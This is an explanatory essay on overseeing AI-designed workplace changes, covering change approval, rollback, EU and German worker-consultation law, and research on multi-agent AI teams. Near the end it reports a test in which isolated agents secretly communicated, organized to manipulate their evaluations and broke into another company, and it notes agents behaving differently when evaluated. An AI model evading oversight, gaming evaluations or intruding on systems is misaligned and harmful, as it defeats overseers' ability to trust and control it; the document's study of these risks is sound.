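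Most changes need little scrutiny. The Safety Directors Forum guide recommends approving low-category changes promptly and "with minimum bureaucracy", and ONR accepts a simpler process at low-hazard sites. At Braben and Morris's factory, every change starts with 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it affects any specialist knowledge. If all the answers are no, the change needs only a sign-off. Suppose the support centre makes 100 changes a year, of which 90 take 15 minutes to review, nine take two days and one takes a month. The reviews would take about 41 working days in total, compared with 2,000 if every change got a month's review.

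A firm outside these industries would need its own way to categorize changes. Tait and Whitehead describe the tests railways use, which are easier to adapt than nuclear ones. The criteria are how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether the operator can monitor and reverse it, and what other recent changes add to the risk. The leaner routing in proposal (b) is easy to monitor and reverse, but the removal of the team leaders is hard to monitor and hard to reverse.

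Light scrutiny for minor changes is safe only if people classify changes honestly, and a manager in a hurry has a reason to classify a change as minor. Neither that manager nor the AI that designed the change should decide its final classification.

A stronger objection is that nobody has shown how much harm these procedures prevent. Tait and Whitehead review several other accidents that followed reorganizations, such as the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two people after the company had moved experienced engineers off the site. Such cases are good evidence that a reorganization can contribute to a disaster, but they leave out the reorganizations that went well and can't show what a formal procedure would have changed. None of these guides and case studies compares accident rates with and without a formal procedure. The Humber factory's decision to drop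 the job merger is encouraging, but the merger might never have led to an accident.

The evidence that people ignore the procedures is better. Before the Humber factory redesigned its system, managers often filled in the forms after the change or not at all. According to the Safety Directors Forum guide, many assessments at nuclear sites still happen after the change. Hickson & Welch had formal procedures for cleaning some of its other vessels, but nobody consulted them before the fire. The support centre could enforce some of its rules through software. For example, the payroll system could reject any new bonus formula without an approval number.

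### What a rollback can restore

Rollback means withdrawing a design and restoring the earlier arrangement. Software settings are the easiest thing to restore, but the effects of the change still take time to clear. Suppose the leaner routing sends a desk 9.5 tickets an hour and its tired staff can handle only 9. After a 40-hour week, about 20 extra tickets are waiting. If the company then returns to 8 tickets an hour and the staff recover their old speed of 10, they will need about ten more hours to clear the backlog, and some customers may have left by then.

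A company can cancel a bonus for closing tickets on any payday, but workers who have learned that nobody checks closed tickets may keep closing them early. Parents at daycare centers in Haifa similarly kept picking up their children late after a fine for lateness ended. Some workers may also resent losing money they had come to expect.

Losing staff is the hardest part of a change to reverse. The company can recreate the post of team leader in an afternoon, but the new team leaders won't know which customers need special handling or which workers struggle. ONR suggests that where the consequences could be serious, an operator may need to remain able to reverse a change for some time. Suppose the support centre tried the change in five of its 40 teams first and gave those five team leaders other work for a year. If all the team leaders' salaries together are worth 4% of output, as in the earlier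 example, keeping these five would cost about 0.5% of a year's output, which seems a reasonable price for being able to reverse the change.

### An approval file for the support centre

The overseer could record the main decisions about each proposal in one short file. The figures are illustrative, and a real file would name a person as the owner.

| | (a) Ticket bonus | (b) Leaner routing | (c) No team leaders |
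|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Significant, because it affects everyone's pay | Significant, because customers could wait for hours | Major, because it is hard to monitor and reverse |
| Evidence required | A search for profitable tricks and a successful 12-week pilot in 20 teams | A second queueing model, including a test with slower staff | A map of every task and tests of likely emergencies |
| Hold points | After the pilot, and after three months in 30 teams | After two weeks in 5 teams, and after a busy month in 20 | Before any job changes, after six months in 5 teams, and after a year in 15 |
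| Halt trigger | Reopened tickets 5 percentage points above the comparison teams for two weeks | Average time to a solution above one hour for two days | Newcomers solving 10% fewer problems than newcomers who have a team leader |
| Owner | Head of pay | Head of operations | Chief executive |
| Rollback plan | Restore the old pay formula, and let workers keep what they have earned | Restore the old settings the same day, and pay overtime to clear the backlog | Return the team leaders, who have been doing other work in the meantime |

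The owner is responsible for carrying out the change, but the overseer can halt it without the owner's agreement, and only she can let it resume. Some halts will be false alarms. Five teams of 25 would have only about a dozen newcomers in six months, so a few slow learners could set off the trigger for proposal (c). These false alarms are acceptable because a pause does little harm while the team leaders still work for the company.

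The AI designer can draft the file, but it shouldn't be able to change the triggers or sign off a hold point. Any later revision, such as raising the bonus from £1 to £1.50 per ticket, needs its own approval.

The overseer also has to consider the three proposals together. She shouldn't let the company remove any team leaders until it has finished testing the bonus and found another way to check closed tickets.

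## What the law gives the people who will live under the design

The approval file names an owner and an overseer, but none of the 1,000 people who will work under the design has to agree to it. If the support centre were in the European Union, two kinds of law might give them a say. Recent laws on data and AI mostly protect individuals when a computer makes or supports a decision about them. These laws fit an AI designer badly, because it drafts a rule for everybody and leaves the decision to a manager. Older labour laws give workers' representatives rights over pay systems and reorganizations, whoever designed them.

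### Whether drafting a scheme counts as making a decision

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include AI intended to make decisions affecting terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. An agent like Luna, which watched shop staff through cameras and recommended a dismissal, would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU.

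The ticket bonus is less clear. Pay is a term of the work relationship, and the Act's wording isn't limited to decisions about one person at a time. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes tools that determine pay among its examples. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only sort documents. But BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* explains that a human signature isn't enough to qualify a system for this exemption, because the test is how people make the decision in practice. If a manager adopts the AI's bonus formula unchanged, the AI has greatly influenced her decision.

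However, writing a proposal may not be the same as making a decision. Under the draft guidelines, the test for several AI systems working together is whether they materially influence "an individual decision", according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. The bonus scheme contains no individual decision until the payroll office applies it to someone. Classification also depends on the purpose the provider intended, and a general chatbot isn't sold for setting pay. But a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

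A product sold for designing pay schemes is therefore probably high-risk, while a chatbot that gives a manager ideas she then rewrites probably isn't. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind a court. Whether the leaner routing is high-risk depends largely on whether it uses workers' behaviour or traits, as it does when it sends hard tickets to the fastest workers but not when it sends each ticket to whoever is free. Removing the team leaders is the least certain case, because the AI selects posts rather than people, but the people in those posts may lose their jobs.

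For now, the classification has little practical effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the law to postpone the main high-risk duties, which start on 2 December 2027 for employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Employers will then have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but won't have to ask their opinion. A ban that has applied since February 2025 prevents the support centre from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so an AI designer couldn't lawfully base a bonus on how cheerful workers sound.

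### The right to challenge a result

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A manager who considers the AI's draft and adopts it has made the decision herself, and the draft isn't a decision about any particular worker. But a careless approval might not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

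Article 22 is more likely to matter once the scheme is running. Suppose the payroll software calculates Ana's bonus with no human involvement, and the amount is large enough to affect her significantly. The company might be able to justify this as necessary for her contract, but it would have to let her contest the result and have a person review it. That person can check whether the software counted her tickets correctly, but doesn't have to consider whether paying £1 a ticket is a good idea.

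Workers can also ask for the data a company holds about them, as Uber drivers have done to defend their rights. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that would weaken such rights, according to a study by a trade-union research institute described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The changes were still a proposal in November 2026.

A system can comply with even a strong data-protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

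### Stronger rights for couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It covers automated systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting these people, including decisions about their earnings and how their work is organized. An AI that drafts a new pay formula for riders arguably supports such a decision. The directive requires platforms to:

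- explain the main factors their systems take into account and how much each one matters, including before changes that affect working conditions;
- explain significant decisions to the people affected, and answer a request for review within two weeks;
- evaluate the effects of the systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved;
- assess risks to health, including mental health, and avoid putting undue pressure on workers;
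- consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing their use.

The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert, as long as the cost is reasonable.

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to implement this one, and on that day the Commission was still urging them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). If a government is late, a rider generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The directive wouldn't help the support centre's staff in any case, because they have ordinary jobs.

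### The Parliament's request for a wider law

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked for similar protection in all workplaces, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions. Employers would have to tell workers about systems they use or plan to use, according to the Parliament's summary, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). New systems and updates that directly affect pay, task allocation or working time would count as decisions likely to change work organization substantially.

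That last phrase matters because a 2002 EU directive already requires larger employers to consult workers' representatives about such decisions, with a view to reaching agreement. The directive applies whether a consultant, a manager or an AI drafted the plan, so it would probably cover the removal of the team leaders today. The resolution would make it harder for an employer to argue that a software update is too minor for consultation. But some uncertainty would remain, because a system that only drafts a bonus scheme might not "directly" affect pay.

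The Parliament's summary refers to "a proposal", not a "legislative" one, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) notes that the text avoided specifying a legal form. In its reply of 10 March 2026, which a parliamentary source called "real doublespeak", the Commission repeated its commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but only after consulting employers and unions. It also wanted to avoid duplicating the AI Act and the GDPR.

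The Commission has since planned a chapter on algorithmic management (software that does or supports managers' tasks) for its Quality Jobs Act. On 7 December 2026, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the Commission was due to publish the Act on 15 December and that unions wanted the text reworked. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the Act before it could take effect.

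Nobody knows how many people such a law would cover. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and another in which 14.5% of firms used it. It advises caution because the surveys asked different questions. Neither figure shows how often AI designed the rules.

### A German works council and the three proposals

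German law gives workers more power over designs. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with the employer. If they haven't elected one, nobody can use the rights below. Suppose the support centre is in Germany and has a council.

| Proposal | The council's rights | If the two sides can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ticket bonus | Joint decision on how the bonus works | A conciliation committee decides |
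| (b) Leaner routing | Consultation on the new work process, and joint decision on software that can monitor staff | The committee decides about the monitoring |
| (c) No team leaders | Information, consultation and negotiation | The company can go ahead, but the committee can usually impose compensation for those who lose out |

The conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council's strongest right is over the bonus, the proposal most likely to change how people behave. The council has a say in how a voluntary bonus is shared out, but the company can generally decide whether to offer one and how much to spend on it. For proposal (c), where mistakes are hardest to reverse, the council can delay the change and make it more expensive but can't forbid it.

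Courts have interpreted the rule on monitoring broadly. It can cover any software able to track individuals' performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use the software that way. Ticket software that logs who closed each ticket would qualify.

In Germany, guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss also need the works council's consent, and since 2021 the law has stated that this applies even when AI helped to write them. The same reform requires employers to consult the council about planned uses of AI in work processes, and presumes that the council needs an expert when it has to assess AI. The council's rights over pay depend on what the design does, so who drafted it matters much less than elsewhere in the EU, where a court might have to decide whether an AI designer "makes decisions".

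California took a similar approach to one kind of rule, the warehouse quota. Since 2022, large warehouse employers have had to give workers a written description of any quota they can be punished for missing, and they may not enforce quotas that prevent workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. The law applies whether a person or an AI set the quota, but it gives workers no right to be consulted, and it wouldn't cover a support centre. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, which would have required employers to give notice of automated systems used in employment decisions and to involve a person in dismissals.

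### What consultation can add

The case for consultation rests on workers' knowledge as well as on fairness. Support workers know which tickets are easy and which customers give up without writing in again, and an AI designer may have no record of either. They also suffer much of the harm if the design is bad. Staff involvement in safety assessments has a similar purpose.

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested the idea for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in the experiment, which used a simulated algorithmic management system with adjustable settings that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works-council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

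Aloisi and De Stefano cite this experiment as finding that consultation preserved the gains. The result is more modest, because the system was a simulation and the gains were judged by what participants thought of the agreed design. The experiment also covered only three firms in one country, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. German managers are used to works councils with legal power, so managers elsewhere might be less willing to compromise. Wider surveys described in the OECD's *AI and work* link consultation to better outcomes for workers, but firms that consult their staff may be better employers in other ways too.

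Consultation can also be a formality. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and want collective bargaining over its design.

Employers have reasonable objections to this. Negotiations can take months, which delays the benefits of a good design. The people consulted may also defend their own position. The team leaders know best what proposal (c) would destroy, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. Workers who have found a way to exploit the ticket bonus have a reason not to report it. A council elected by 1,000 people may neglect the 15 on the night shift, much as a majority vote could.

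Giving workers control over rewards can also create new ways to game them. Altiorem's *Power to the personnel?* summarizes a study that compared rewards chosen by managers with rewards decided by workers' votes. Under voting, workers were 37.7 percentage points more likely to report getting a share of a reward because they had voted for the winner. The study was about who should win a prize rather than what the rules should be, but it is a good reason not to treat workers' approval as proof that a scheme is sound.

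These objections are stronger against a veto than against early consultation. The overseer can check a team leader's claims against records of who asked for help and set a deadline for comments. If an AI designer proposes hundreds of small changes a week, the company and the council could negotiate limits in advance and let the software make routine changes within them. One large German telecommunications company has similar agreements, which require it to consult the works council before buying new technology and to outline its digital plans for the next two years.

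### What a representative would need to see

A representative who receives only the finished bonus formula and a page of reasons can't do much more than object to it. To contest an AI-written design, she would need:

- the exact rule, and a list of changes since the last version;
- the instructions the company gave the AI designer, including the goal and anything it had to leave unchanged;
- the main alternatives the AI or the manager rejected, and how many designs the AI tried;
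- the data and any simulation behind the forecast, in a form that an expert can rerun;
- the predicted effects on each group of workers as well as the average;
- the plan for a pilot, the conditions for stopping it and the name of the person who can do so.

The manager's instructions to the AI matter because a representative may object to the goal rather than the formula. If the manager asked for the cheapest way to raise ticket closures, it is not surprising that the AI didn't protect the time for difficult customers. The rejected alternatives might include a scheme that saves nearly as much and puts much less pressure on staff.

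A forecast for each group can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. Suppose the company pays for the £1-a-ticket bonus by cutting basic pay by £5 an hour. Day workers close six tickets an hour, so they gain £1 an hour. Night workers get harder faults and close three an hour, so they lose £2 an hour, or £70 in a 35-hour week. With 985 day workers and 15 night workers, the average gain is about 95p an hour. A representative with last month's tickets could work this out in an afternoon, then ask for a higher rate for hard faults or a guarantee that nobody earns less.

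None of the laws above clearly entitles her to the whole list. The Platform Work Directive comes close for the factors in a running system, but it doesn't explicitly mention the instructions behind a draft or the designs a manager rejected. A company may object that some of this is confidential. German works councils already have a legal duty to keep business secrets, so a German employer could share the material with the council without publishing it. The timing matters as much as the contents, because a representative who sees the file before the pilot can still suggest a different measure of success or a group to include in the pilot.

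## When the members of the organization are AI agents

A works council protects people, but AI agents may also do some of the support centre's work. A team of agents still needs a design that specifies which agent receives a ticket first, what it passes on and which agent checks the reply. An AI designer can write that design too, and try out hundreds of versions without hiring or retraining anyone.

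### Searching for a workflow automatically

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method called AFlow. Each workflow is a short computer program that calls language models in a certain order, along with the written instructions for each call. The search repeats four steps 20 times:

1. It picks one of the four best workflows so far, mostly in favour of higher scores but partly at random.
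2. A language model reads that workflow's code and past scores and proposes an edit, such as adding an agent to check the answer.
3. The edited workflow runs on 20 test puzzles, such as Sudokus, and an ordinary program checks the answers.
4. The search records the share of correct answers and the cost, then returns to step 1.

The winner's score is partly luck, as it is for the best of many schemes tested on a simulator. Testing on new puzzles would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal problems that the score doesn't measure. A correct answer to a Sudoku harms nobody, so an agent that looks for harm does nothing to raise the score, and the search can drop it. The score also doesn't reward workflows that a person could follow or interrupt. If the support centre scored workflows by tickets closed per dollar, the search would probably remove the agent that asks customers whether their problem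 has gone away.

### Whether a designed structure helps

AFlow normally discards every workflow except the winner. Cadet and colleagues kept them all, which gave them 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle, and looked for features that went with high scores. They then checked these features on searches they had set aside:

- Workflows with a shared document, which agents read and add to in turn, typically scored 13.5 percentage points higher than workflows without one.
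- Workflows with longer instructions scored 11.8 points higher.
- Workflows that began with several agents working separately, before another agent combined their answers, scored 4.5 points lower.

The wording of the instructions therefore seems to matter about as much as the structure. The evidence is correlational, and Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself improves an instruction. On one navigation puzzle, workflows built from small models averaged 89%, while a stronger model answering alone scored 10%. But the stronger model had only one attempt, and a workflow could call its models up to 20 times, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

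Teams of agents can also perform worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that a decentralized team did 9.2% better on web navigation, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps had to satisfy a sequence of constraints.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest case against assigning roles. Dochkina ran about 25,000 tasks with teams of up to 256 agents. In some teams, a coordinator gave every agent a role and they all worked at once. In others, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or stayed out. On complex planning tasks with 16 agents, the fixed-order teams scored 0.875, which was 14% higher than the 0.767 scored by teams with a coordinator. In a smaller test with eight agents, the fixed-order teams also scored 44%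 higher than teams whose agents all chose their roles at the same time.

This is weaker evidence against roles than the title suggests. The agents that chose their own roles could see other agents' finished work, which may explain much of the gain. They also worked in a fixed order, which is itself a designed structure. When Dochkina compared free with fixed roles more directly, free roles improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results by 3.5% and worsened GLM-5's by 9.6%. The tasks were invented, and an AI model graded the answers.

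In other experiments, structure made little difference. Groups of agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had prescribed roles, some had a "CEO", and some organized themselves. All the games were bad. The version of the model mattered much more. Groups of 80 older agents proposed hundreds of code changes and merged few of them, while newer ones merged most of theirs.

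### Problems that each agent leaves to another

A team of AI agents can do its assigned job well and still behave worse than a single agent would. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this across 12 consulting and software tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

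In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared one agent's choice with that of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

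With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of the sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An overseer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from its members' capabilities or from its behaviour on a different task.

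Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Each programmer agent kept to its own part. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat high because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The link was much weaker in the recommender task.

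The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows the estimated change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | +15.2 |
| One programmer made safety lead | +26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 |

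Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The safety lead, unlike a reviewer, was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. At the support centre, one agent could likewise be responsible for whether the customer's problem is solved and have the power to reopen any ticket. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so the support centre would have to check that this works with its own models.

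### One agent for each person or one for everyone

The agents in those teams all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent handled everybody's requests, it achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

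Many agents did nothing. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of 16. Separate agents also did worse on average at booking urgent clinic appointments, arranging group orders and merging software changes before a deadline, though the gap varied a lot between models.

A fix that worked in one setting often failed in another. In the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. In group orders, letting only a lead agent pay worked about as well as running the failed order again. The problem was that agents paid before reading their messages. When software blocked payment until the agent had read them, Opus 5 teams honoured the request they had missed in 73% of previously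 failed orders, compared with 46% on an ordinary rerun.

A single agent that serves everyone is often the better design when a company can choose it. But people with conflicting interests may not want to confide in the same agent, and agents from different companies may interact without anyone having designed the arrangement.

### Changing only the rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, isolated the effect of trading rules in a small market with four buyers and four sellers, all language models. Chupilkin changed only those rules and held constant the most each buyer would pay, the least each seller would accept, and the instructions about payoffs.

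In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The call market achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. When buyers and sellers bargained in random pairs instead, the figure fell to 56.4%, partly because a buyer willing to pay 70 might meet a seller who needed 85. In a third market, a continuous auction, agents arrived in random order and could accept an existing offer or post their own.

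| Rules | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Continuous auction | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Chupilkin tried five sets of rules, and the continuous auction worked best for Claude and worst for Gemini. A company that tested its rules on one model and then switched to another could end up with the wrong rules. The experiment used a single set of values and costs, so we can infer little from its percentages about other markets, and nothing reliable about human traders.

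### What is easier and harder to test

An overseer can run far more trials on agents than on people. Running all the workflows in the AFlow study cost about $4,450, and Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team structure about 30 times. More realistic trials are slower. Running every arrangement once in three of Paliskara and colleagues' settings takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another.

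Rollback is also easier with AI agents. A company can restore its agents' files and memories to the day before a rule began, whereas the parents in Haifa couldn't forget what they had learned from the fine. The company still can't take back emails the agents sent in the meantime.

The logs record every message, which would be impossible in a pilot with people, but they reveal less than they seem to. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), agents wrote a short plan before each bid in an auction. Some changes to the instructions improved the bids without improving the understanding shown in the plans as much, and others changed the plans without improving the bids. An overseer should therefore judge a design mainly by what the agents do.

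Unlike a company's staff, AI agents can all be replaced overnight by a software update. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) moved formal accountability for an answer from a "chair" agent to a "critic". On one set of questions, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.48 because, under that procedure, the accountable agent wrote the final answer, and the critic ran on a different model. Under procedures that ignored which agent was accountable, the move had no consistent effect. The better choice of accountable agent also changed when the researchers used other models. Each test had only ten questions, but their advice to test a structure again after changing the model seems sound.

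Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between a server that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. The agents were told that the larger server had just started working again. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 under one set of instructions, all nine chose the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server sat idle. Agents running on two other models spread their jobs better when each was given a different number, with no instructions on how to use it.

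If a model misreads a rule, 500 copies of it may all misread it in the same way, so a pilot with 500 copies may reveal little more than a pilot with one.

Agents may behave differently if they can tell they are being evaluated. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, to learn how the evaluation worked. Human workers in a pilot may also try to look good, but they seldom go that far. The overseer should keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach and compare their behaviour in tests with samples of their ordinary work.

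### Whether principles of human organization carry over

Making one agent responsible for safety follows a long-standing practice in human organizations. Groups of agents also share a well-known weakness of committees, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents a set of shared facts and giving each agent other facts that only it had. The right choice depended on the private facts. Groups running most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, so this weakness may fade.

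Punishment carried over less well. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish or reward one another. People in an earlier experiment had punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the AI models rewarded more than they punished, and several hardly punished at all. One of them, Llama 3.3, still contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. These models are old now, but the result shows that some agents can cooperate as well as people without the punishment that people rely on, while others can fail to cooperate even when punishment is available.

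Törnberg gives a reason to expect more such differences. Human institutions often depend on reputation and lasting relationships, whereas an operator can copy an agent or replace it under a new name. He proposes placing matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. The evidence so far supports taking ideas from human organizations, provided somebody tests each one on the agents that will work under it.

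### When people and agents share the work

Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and AI, but none of these experiments included people as members of the organization. Chen and colleagues list human approval among the things they didn't test. There is therefore little direct evidence about how a tested design would work in a mixed team, though it is easy to see how the design could fail.

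Suppose ten agents at the support centre each send four unusual refunds an hour for approval. In a test with only agents, another agent approves them within seconds. In the real centre, a manager receives all 40 an hour but can review only 20. Either the queue grows by 20 every hour, or she starts approving refunds without reading them.

Agents can also change the work left for people. Suppose half of all tickets take a worker five minutes and half take 15, so she closes six an hour and earns £6 in bonuses. If agents take all the short ones, she closes four an hour and earns £4. A bonus scheme that worked well in a pilot with people would pay her less for harder work. Replies might also go unchecked if workers assume the agents have checked them and the agents leave the checking to the workers.

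Testing people and agents separately would miss all of this, so the company needs to pilot the design with whole teams that include both. It also has to keep the agents on the same model throughout. If the provider replaces the model halfway through a 12-week pilot, the company has run two six-week pilots of different designs.
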